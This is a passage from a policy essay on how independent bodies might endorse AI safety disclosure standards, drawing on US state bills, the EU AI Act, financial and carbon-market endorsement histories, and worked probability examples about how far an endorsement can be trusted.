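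The Illinois audit covers the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, but the duty to report critical safety incidents is in another section. An auditor might still look at incidents, since a developer must follow its own framework, which must describe how the developer responds to them. But the audit need not check that the developer reported every incident to the state, even though Illinois could accept a federal law only if that law provided for audits of incident reporting.

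| Scheme | What is recognised | Who decides | Main criteria | Benefit | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 56 | A code of practice | AI Office and AI Board | Covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 | An easier way to show compliance | No set procedure; monitoring may lead to a new assessment |
| California SB 53 | A federal law, regulation or guidance document | Office of Emergency Services | Incident reporting at least equivalent; aimed at catastrophic risk | Counts as meeting the state's section on incidents | The office must revoke it if the conditions fail |
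| Illinois SB 315, federal rules | A federal law, regulation or guidance document | Emergency management agency, consulting the attorney general | As in California, plus equivalent audits and a similar approach to risk | Counts as meeting the whole act | The agency must update its guidance if the conditions fail |
| Illinois SB 315, annual audit | An audit report, though no official approves it | The developer chooses the auditor | Competence, no financial interest, accepted auditing standards | Meets the duty to have an audit | No procedure; skipping the audit can cost up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
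| California SB 813 | An auditor, and standards for audits | Government Operations Agency | Expertise, staff, handling of conflicts, independence | Official status; audits to an identified standard are relevant in court | Suspension or termination of the auditor's status |
| California AB 1405 | An auditor's registration | Government Operations Agency | Required information, then rules of conduct | Permission to sell audits | Removal after notice and a chance to respond |

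None of the American schemes recognises a disclosure standard written by an independent body, the kind of recognition that would matter most to an endorsing body. They do show that legislators are willing to give legal effect to other people's rules and judgements, though that effect is usually limited.

### Two plans for compulsory standards

Americans for Responsible Innovation would go further. Under its August 2026 plan, a federal regulator would set minimum standards for safety frameworks. The standards would apply to any developer that had trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each framework would have to cover five areas: weapons (such as biological and nuclear), cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy (including loss of control). For each area, the developer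 would say how it tests for the risk, why those tests are sufficient, which results would make it act, and when it would notify the government.

The plan requires reviews of both compliance and adequacy, so a company couldn't pass just by following an undemanding framework. Accredited private auditors could eventually take on much of the compliance work, but the government would always judge adequacy itself.

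It also treats state law more carefully than the Illinois clause does. Complying with a federal duty would satisfy a state duty only if the federal one covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. Developers would get no immunity, safe harbour or presumption against liability in return. Withdrawal would be blunt but reliable, because the whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

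One weakness of the plan is that the regulator would both write the standards and decide whether developers met them. Developers, government scientists and independent researchers would all contribute, but nobody outside the process would judge whether the minimum was high enough. An endorsing body could do this without any change to the plan, by assessing the federal standards as it would anyone else's. Congress could read its verdict before deciding on renewal.

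Australia is further along politically, but has published less detail. On 10 November 2026, the day it released the recommendations of its review of the Medicare incident, the government announced that it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI. In Piper Alderman's account, companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place during development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
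- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The government has not yet said which companies it would cover, what would count as an incident, how fast "rapidly" is, or when any of this would start. The last duty on the list would effectively give legal force to standards that don't exist yet, so it matters a great deal who writes the updates and whether anyone independent reviews them.

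### How a legal benefit becomes a shield

The original version of SB 813 is the most direct example of the danger. California's attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The law firm Pillsbury told clients in April 2025 that certification could become "a strategic asset that delivers legal protection and reputational advantage". The presumption was removed before the bill became law, leaving only the sentence about relevant evidence.

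An example shows why the presumption worried people. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs its victims $200 million. The victims would win in court 60% of the time without the presumption and 20% of the time with it.

- Without the presumption, the developer's expected liability is 0.01 × 0.6 × $200 million, or $1.2 million a year.
- With the presumption, it is 0.01 × 0.2 × $200 million, or $400,000 a year.

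Suppose an extra safeguard would halve the chance of an accident for $500,000 a year. Without the presumption, the safeguard would save the developer $600,000 a year in liability, so the developer would buy it. With the presumption, it would save only $200,000, so the developer wouldn't. Certification would then make the model more dangerous unless the certifier required the safeguard.

These numbers are invented, and developers don't decide everything by expected liability, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the exact figures. A legal benefit weakens the pressure the law already applies, so the standard has to require at least as much as that pressure would have achieved.

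Certifiers could make matters worse if developers can choose among several and each earns fees from those it certifies, because a lenient certifier will attract more business. The presumption would then become easier to earn, though it would be worth the same to a developer whichever certifier it chose.

A standard can also weaken during negotiation. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act complained that the third draft of the Code made assessing and reducing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy "suddenly entirely voluntary". Their letter concerned a draft, not the text that the Commission later assessed. Even so, companies that expect a legal benefit from a document have a strong reason to ask that it require less, and a drafter who badly wants their signatures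 has a reason to agree.

### Paying for participation

Supporters of legal benefits reply that a demanding standard helps nobody if companies don't adopt it. The same calculation supports them if the safeguard costs $800,000 a year instead of $500,000. Without a presumption, the safeguard saves the developer only $600,000, so the developer won't buy it, even though it would spare the victims $1 million a year in expected harm.

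If the state offers the presumption only to developers that install the safeguard, the developer pays $800,000 for it and faces $200,000 in expected liability. The total of $1 million is less than the $1.2 million it would have faced outside the scheme, so it joins. The victims recover less money, but their expected uncompensated loss stays at $800,000 a year because accidents are half as likely. A presumption can therefore improve safety when the standard requires something the developer would not otherwise have done.

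Whether benefits are needed depends on what the law already requires. SB 53 already requires the developers it covers to report, so a presumption would be an unneeded benefit for them. The argument for benefits is stronger for voluntary schemes. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed the EU Code for fairly modest benefits, which suggests that a state needn't offer immunity to get companies to join, though these companies had to comply with the AI Act anyway and may have signed for convenience. xAI signed only one chapter, so companies do seem to weigh the burden of each part.

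New auditing firms may need help too, because one large lawsuit could ruin them. Americans for Responsible Innovation would consider giving private auditors limited protection from lawsuits while government examiners also check the same risks, then reducing it once people rely mainly on the auditors. It warns against a market "that enjoys immunity from its own negligent conduct". The logic is sound, but the protection may be hard to remove once the industry is used to it.

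Some benefits encourage companies to take part without protecting them from the consequences of harm. A state can accept one document for several purposes, answer questions faster, or give smaller developers technical help. The Australian government has accepted a recommendation to explore "limited use protections", though the November announcement did not mention them. These would restrict how officials taking enforcement action against a company could use some of the information it had volunteered about an unauthorised activity. Unlike a certificate, which rewards a developer for good results, the protections would reward it for reporting bad ones. Drafters would need to ensure that a company couldn't use a late confession to protect itself from evidence the regulator had found independently.

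An endorsing body has little control over the legal effects of its approval. It might approve a standard because the standard gives regulators useful information, and two years later a legislature might decide that following it proves reasonable care. The body can guard against this by stating which legal effects its evidence would support. For example, a verdict could read: "We find this standard suitable for replacing duplicate reports to regulators. We did not assess whether a developer that follows it has taken reasonable care." A lawyer for an injured person could then cite the second sentence in court to show that the endorsement did not cover reasonable care.

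## Credibility: how much an endorsement should be believed

However carefully an endorsing body words its verdict, readers still have to decide how much to believe it. Anyone who relies on an endorsement accepts five claims:

1. The body fixed its criteria before it saw the standard.
2. It can tell a good standard from a bad one.
3. It would refuse a bad one.
4. Users act on the verdict.
5. Companies report truthfully under the standard.

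The claims about criteria, skill and refusal determine whether the verdict is likely to be right. But a correct verdict achieves nothing if nobody acts on it or if companies lie in their reports.

### What failure would look like

A body that sets its criteria after seeing a standard can choose ones the standard already meets. The likely sign is a list that follows the standard's own headings and includes no requirement the standard fails to meet. Setting criteria early is safer, but they go out of date. If testers found a new kind of dangerous behaviour in June, a body that had fixed its list in January would be foolish to ignore the discovery when judging a standard in September. It could add a criterion, provided that it announced the change and also applied the new criterion to the standards it had already endorsed.

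Someone could test the reviewers' skill by giving them two versions of a standard that differ in one clause. One requires developers to test the model they release, while the other lets them test any earlier version of it. A body that approves both has missed a fault that could make many reports worthless.

A body's unwillingness to refuse weak standards is harder to spot, because the body can leave them "under review" for years or privately advise the standard setter to withdraw. Its published record would then contain only approvals. Outsiders can count refusals only if the body names every standard it receives and dates each decision.

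Users' behaviour is easy to misread. Regulators who adopt an endorsed standard may have trusted the endorsing body or liked the standard for other reasons, and the standard could be poor in either case. A verdict would fail most clearly if no regulator, insurer or customer mentioned it when making a decision.

The body has least control over whether disclosures are true, since a company can follow every clause of a standard and still invent its results. It can only judge whether the standard makes lies hard to hide, mainly by requiring evidence and independent checks.

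### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose a reader thinks a new standard is as likely to be good as bad, and the endorsing body approves 95% of good standards. How far an approval should raise the reader's confidence depends on how many bad standards the body also approves. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(good | approved) = pg ÷ (pg + (1 − p)b)

Here p is the reader's starting probability that the standard is good, g is the share of good standards that the body approves, and b is the share of bad ones it approves.

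In a hypothetical pool of 100 good standards and 100 bad ones, a lenient body and a stricter body each approve 95 of the good standards. The lenient body also approves 80 bad ones, so 54% of its approvals are good. The stricter body approves 30 bad ones, so 76% of its approvals are good.

| Share of bad standards approved | Confidence after approval, starting from 50% | Confidence after approval, starting from 25% | Confidence after refusal, starting from 50% |
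|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 54% | 28% | 20% |
| 30% | 76% | 51% | 7% |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 5% |

The lenient body's approval is almost worthless, and getting better at recognising good standards wouldn't help much. If it approved every good standard and still approved 80% of bad ones, a reader's confidence that an approved standard was good would rise to only 56%. If a harsh body wrongly refused 40% of good standards but approved only 5% of bad ones, that confidence would be 92%. However, the harsh body would leave some useful standards without endorsement.

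A reader who remembers how poorly the companies' safety frameworks scored in 2025 might start by putting the chance that a standard is good below 50%, although those scores were for companies rather than standards. A reader who starts at 25% should still think a standard is probably bad after the lenient body has approved it.

Endorsing bodies don't publish their values of b, so readers have to infer them from each body's record of decisions. If half of all standards are good, the lenient body approves 87.5% of everything it sees and the stricter one 62.5%. If a reader starts with even odds on which kind of body this is, then after five approvals in a row the odds are more than five to one that it is the lenient kind. An unbroken run of approvals should therefore make readers trust the next one less, unless they have reason to think that only good standards were submitted.

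### IOSCO: many adopters, uncertain cause

Many countries adopted the ISSB's standards after IOSCO endorsed them, although sources count adoption differently. In June 2025 the IFRS Foundation (2025) counted 36 jurisdictions that had adopted or otherwise used the standards, or were finalising steps to do so. S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026) lists 35 that had adopted them by 22 July 2026, whether as voluntary or compulsory standards, and 11 more that planned to. Deloitte's *Adoption of IFRS Sustainability Disclosure Standards by jurisdiction* (2026), dated 13 July 2026, lists 25 adopters, not counting the EU and the United States, which wrote their own rules. It puts several others, including Canada and China, in a separate group that has issued local standards.

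Roughly a quarter of the about 130 jurisdictions that IOSCO represents had adopted the standards three years after the endorsement. The UN SSE, a United Nations initiative for stock exchanges, estimates that the 40 or more jurisdictions taking steps towards the standards account for 60% of the world's GDP but only 40% of its stock market value. The United States has the largest stock market, but in May 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind its own climate disclosure rules, which had never taken effect.

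Adoption has also been uneven. Of the 17 jurisdictions that the IFRS Foundation profiled in 2025, 14 aimed to adopt the ISSB's standards fully, two wanted only the climate requirements and one planned to use part of the text. In Deloitte's list, 16 of the 25 adopters use the standards directly and nine have written local versions.

A country can adopt the standards unchanged and still postpone much of the reporting. TriplePundit's *Support for Global Sustainability Reporting Standards is Growing* (2026) names Singapore among the countries that adopted them unchanged. But Deloitte notes that Singapore initially requires only climate-related information, and ESG News' *ISSB Expands ‘Global Passport’ Framework to Align Sustainability Disclosure across Markets* reports that the country gave smaller listed companies five more years. Australia removed references to industry-specific climate metrics.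 China departed furthest from the original by asking companies to consider their effects on people and the planet as well as on investors.

Some governments have retreated from compulsory reporting. In June 2026 Brazil, an early adopter, replaced compulsory reporting for listed companies with "comply or explain", under which a company may ignore the standards if it publishes its reasons. The UK's final rules also use "comply or explain", according to Legal 500's *The UK's New ISSB-based Sustainability Reporting Rules For Listed Companies* (2026), although the regulator had proposed making climate reporting compulsory for most listed companies. South Korea, by contrast, extended its rules to more companies because war in the Middle East had affected energy prices.

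It is unclear how much of this IOSCO caused. *Beyond the Brussels Effect* (Gadinis and Fregoni, 2025) attributes the ISSB's success to its institutional design and its roots in private practice. The ISSB built on frameworks companies already used, kept to a financial definition of materiality they understood, and inherited the IFRS Foundation's reputation. Meanwhile, the EU and the United States, which might have set a rival global standard, were cutting back their own rules.

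Nigeria fits this explanation. *Fourteen Months to Go* (Oyerinde and Olatubosun, 2026) reports that Nigeria announced in November 2022, eight months before IOSCO endorsed the standards, that it would adopt them early. It later adopted them unchanged, but postponed mandatory reporting from 2027 to 2028.

IOSCO may still have helped. At the end of 2024 it launched a network to help members adopt the standards, starting with 32 members of its committee for growth and emerging markets. A regulator that already liked the standards could also use the endorsement to persuade a doubtful finance ministry. How much the endorsement contributed remains unknown, because we can't observe what would have happened without it.

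The adoptions show that many regulators found the standards usable. They provide no evidence that IOSCO would have refused to endorse bad standards, and little evidence that companies report truthfully. Seven of the 25 adopters Deloitte counts have no current proposal to make assurance compulsory.

### The EU: a standard with two holes

The EU has an older procedure for international accounting standards. It calls the procedure "endorsement", but approval makes a standard binding on listed companies, so it is really recognition. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1606/2002* (2002), the Commission can adopt a standard only if:

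- applying it is consistent with a true and fair view of a company's finances;
- it is "conducive to the European public good";
- the information it produces is understandable, relevant, reliable and comparable.

The test of public good lets the EU refuse a technically sound standard that would cause harm in other ways, such as making banks less stable, but it is broad enough to cover almost any political objection. The regulation guards against silent refusal by requiring the Commission to report in good time to a committee of member states if it doesn't intend to propose a standard for adoption.

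By late 2004 the Commission had approved 33 standards. According to Mondo Visione's *Accounting Standards* (2004), it approved about 95% of the text of the next one, IAS 39 on financial instruments, but left out two sets of provisions.

One was the full fair value option, which let companies choose to value financial assets and debts at market prices. A bank in trouble could have used it to report a gain because its own debt had lost value. The European Central Bank and banking supervisors had raised concerns about the option.

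The other concerned hedge accounting, the rules for reporting contracts that offset a company's risks. Most European banks had complained that these provisions would require costly changes and make their results misleadingly volatile.

The Commission called both omissions "purely temporary" and told the accounting board when it expected amendments. Partial refusal worked fairly quickly for the fair value option. Agence Europe's *Commission endorses IAS 39 Fair Value Option* (2005) reports that the board narrowed the option and that the Commission adopted the amended version a year after the original decision, with unanimous support from the member states.

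This record shows that an approving body can refuse part of an important standard and get it changed. But a refusal counts in a body's favour only if the reasons for it serve users. The supervisors who objected to the fair value option used the accounts, whereas the banks that objected to the hedging rules had to follow them. If an AI body struck out a clause on publishing test results because developers found it expensive, that would add to its record of refusals but give the public no reason to trust it.

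The EU's advisers kept some distance from the politics. When Stig Enevoldsen, chairman of the European Financial Reporting Advisory Group (EFRAG), sent the Commission a technical analysis of the omissions, he warned that it implied neither support nor opposition.

EFRAG has also shown that an advisory body can publish a split among its members. IFRS 17, the standard on insurance contracts, requires insurers to group contracts by the year they issued them. According to IAS Plus' *IFRS 17 endorsement in the EU takes next hurdle* (2021), seven members of EFRAG's board thought this requirement met the EU's criteria, seven thought it did not, and two abstained. The EU adopted IFRS 17 in November 2021 but let companies exempt certain contracts from the grouping requirement if their policyholders share risks across generations. Fondazione OIC's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 2021/2036 adopts IFRS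 17 Insurance Contracts* (2021) notes that the Commission should review this exemption by the end of 2027.

### The carbon council that turned down a third of its market

The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market works more like an AI endorsing body would. Companies buy carbon credits to offset their own emissions, and each credit is meant to represent a tonne of greenhouse gas avoided or removed. Private crediting programmes write the methodologies that determine which projects can issue credits. The council, a non-profit, checks those methodologies against its published assessment framework. Credits issued under approved methodologies may carry its Core Carbon Principles label.

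In August 2024 the council refused the label to eight renewable energy methodologies. They failed on additionality, the requirement that a project would not have gone ahead without money from credits, according to the council's announcement in Ethical Marketing News' *Carbon credits from current renewable energy methodologies will not receive high-integrity CCP®*. If a wind farm would have made a profit anyway, a company that buys its credits has paid for no extra reduction in emissions. Argus Media's *Renewable energy carbon credits not eligible for CCP* reports that the council also rejected a methodology for reducing releases of sulphur hexafluoride, a powerful greenhouse gas.

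The eight methodologies covered about 236 million unused credits, or 32% of the market. Bloomberg Law's *Carbon Market Faces Upheaval as 32% of All Credits Fail Test* (2024) also reports that the market had already shrunk by almost a quarter since its peak in 2022. A body that wanted to please the industry would have put off refusing them.

The council later approved a revised methodology for connecting renewable projects to electricity grids, in May 2026, according to Verra (2026), the programme that wrote it. Verra has an interest in presenting the approval as proof of quality, but the council acted as one would hope by refusing a weak text, giving a specific reason, and later accepting a revised version.

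It is still unclear from the council's record how many bad methodologies it approves. The 32% is a share of credits, so it measures how much of the market the refusal affected rather than how strict the council is. MSCI's *Renewable-Energy Carbon Credits Losing Steam* points out that renewable projects already had low ratings when the council acted, so the decision was also less daring than it looked. By then these projects accounted for 30% of all credits ever issued and 36% of those that companies had used, so the refusal came too late for many buyers.

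### Thirty years without criteria

American regulation of credit-rating agencies shows what can happen when officials recognise a judge without stating their criteria. In 1975 the SEC began to let brokers hold less capital against bonds with high ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", but it did not define the term. For about three decades its staff decided case by case, mainly by asking whether the market already relied on an agency's ratings. This made it hard for new agencies to qualify, because the market was unlikely to rely on an agency without official status.

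Other regulators and many investment funds built the ratings into their own rules. A downgrade could therefore force institutions to sell a bond, even if no one had checked whether the agency's ratings predicted defaults.

Congress created a formal registration process for credit rating agencies in 2006, a few years after the leading agencies had rated Enron a safe investment until days before its bankruptcy. When the new rules took effect in 2007, mortgage securities that had the rating agencies' highest ratings were already failing. In 2010 Congress ordered federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their regulations.

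The bad ratings had other causes besides the missing criteria. The agencies took fees from the issuers they rated, and their models underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide. But because the SEC had published no test that an agency could fail, it had no orderly way to withdraw recognition as the evidence against the agencies grew. By 2010, so many rules relied on the ratings that removing the ratings from them took years.

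### What carries over to AI

An endorsing body for AI would have very few standards to judge. The carbon council rejected eight methodologies in one decision, but an AI body might receive only three standards in its first two years, which is too few to estimate its refusal rate.

The body could get more evidence by testing its reviewers on invented standards. Someone outside the body would write 20 standards with serious faults, mix them with sound ones, and publish how many of the faulty ones the reviewers approved. If they approved three, the best estimate of b, the share of faulty standards that get approved, would be 15%, though the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 38%. The planted faults might also be easier to find than real ones, so a good score would give only modest reassurance.

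Having few AI developers is partly an advantage. IOSCO could never read every sustainability report written under the ISSB's standards, but an AI body could read a dozen companies' reports after a year and check whether they contained what users needed to know. However, a refusal to endorse would affect the whole industry at once, and the same few companies would lose each time.

The EU's endorsement process is also too slow for AI. The accounting board issued IFRS 18, on how companies present their financial statements, in April 2024, and the EU approved it about 22 months later, on 13 February 2026 (BDO, *The European Union endorses IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements*, 2026). The OECD replaced the first version of its Hiroshima reporting framework after 16 months, so a review at the EU's pace would have finished after that version was obsolete.

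Even a prompt endorsement loses value over time. Suppose there is a 10% chance in each half-year that some new capability or way of using models makes a good standard inadequate. The chance that it stays adequate for two years is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A reader who was 76% confident on the day of the endorsement should be only 50% confident two years later (0.76 × 0.66), the same as before the endorsement. The 10% is a guess, but any steady rate of change would also lower confidence over time.

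A second endorsement is less useful when experts are scarce. If two bodies each approved 95% of good standards and 30% of bad ones, and made their mistakes independently, approval by both would raise a reader's confidence that a standard is good from 50% to 91%. If both relied on the same four specialists, they would probably miss the same faults, and the second approval might add almost nothing. Each body should therefore name its advisers so readers can see how independent the opinions are.

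The hardest difference is that severe harm may come before anyone has a track record. Accountants learned from bankruptcies, investors in mortgage securities learned how poor the ratings were by losing money, and the carbon market issued credits for more than a decade before the council refused the renewable methodologies. Nobody should have to learn through severe harm that a standard on biological risk was inadequate.

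Smaller incidents can provide some of the missing evidence. An endorsing body could collect past incidents and check whether the right people would have learned of them in time under each standard. SB 53 would probably fail this test on the Medicare breach, while under the EU Code the AI Office would at least learn of a theft of model weights. Readers would learn more from a result such as "this standard would have revealed six of these ten incidents" than from a statement that the standard meets a criterion on incident reporting. Such a result would still provide little evidence about how the standard would work in disasters unlike any so far.

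### False comfort

Suppose a hospital is choosing an AI model and learns that the developer's safety report follows an endorsed standard. Even if the standard has a 76% chance of being good, the figure for the stricter body, and companies report truthfully 90% of the time whatever the standard, the chance that the report is both truthful and written to a good standard is about 68%. A truthful report might also show that the model is dangerous.

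Many readers won't separate these steps. They can easily read "our report follows an endorsed standard" as "our model is endorsed", and a developer's sales staff have no reason to correct them. If the hospital then skips its own trial on patient records because of the endorsement, it loses a better check than the endorsement provides. A lenient body would do the most damage, because its approval justifies only a small rise in confidence but may look the same as a strict body's.

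Defenders of endorsement can reply that readers already hear developers praise their own models, and would have nothing else to go on without an independent judgement. Regulators and professional analysts will probably also understand what an endorsement covers. That is a good reason to publish one, but it doesn't help the hospital or the public unless they also know its limits.

The body should state the limits of its review in the verdict: "We judged the reporting rules. We did not test any model or check any company's report." It can't stop a newspaper from shortening this, but it may be able to stop developers by registering its name and label as trademarks. It could then license them only to companies that print both sentences next to the label, and withdraw the licence from any company that drops the second.

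An expiry date would stop readers from relying on an old judgement. The endorsement might lapse after 18 months, or sooner if the standard setter made a major change. A review date, like the one for the EU's insurance exemption, is weaker because nothing has to happen if the review is late. The body might renew every endorsement automatically to avoid disruption, so it should have to repeat its tests and publish the results before each renewal.

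Some incidents can't wait 18 months. The body should be required to reopen an endorsement when a developer followed the standard and users still did not learn about a serious danger in time. If the developer broke the standard, the fault may lie with enforcement instead. The body could announce within 30 days whether it is reopening the case and decide within another 90. Meanwhile, it would mark the endorsement as under review, so that nobody relies on it without knowing that.

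Withdrawing an endorsement will be embarrassing, because the body has to admit either that it was wrong or that the standard no longer works. Withdrawal will be easier if the body has options between full approval and complete rejection. It could withdraw its approval from one clause, as the EU did with IAS 39, and say what change would restore it. Companies would need time to adjust, but the body should tell users about the withdrawal immediately.

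Publishing dissent would show readers how close a decision was. Readers could not tell from IOSCO's "fully meet" whether anyone had disagreed. Insurers and investors could see from EFRAG's seven-to-seven vote exactly which requirement was in doubt. A company that wants to ignore a standard will probably quote the dissenters, but a dissent confined to one clause gives it little excuse to ignore the others. Users can also judge the dissenters' reasons for themselves.
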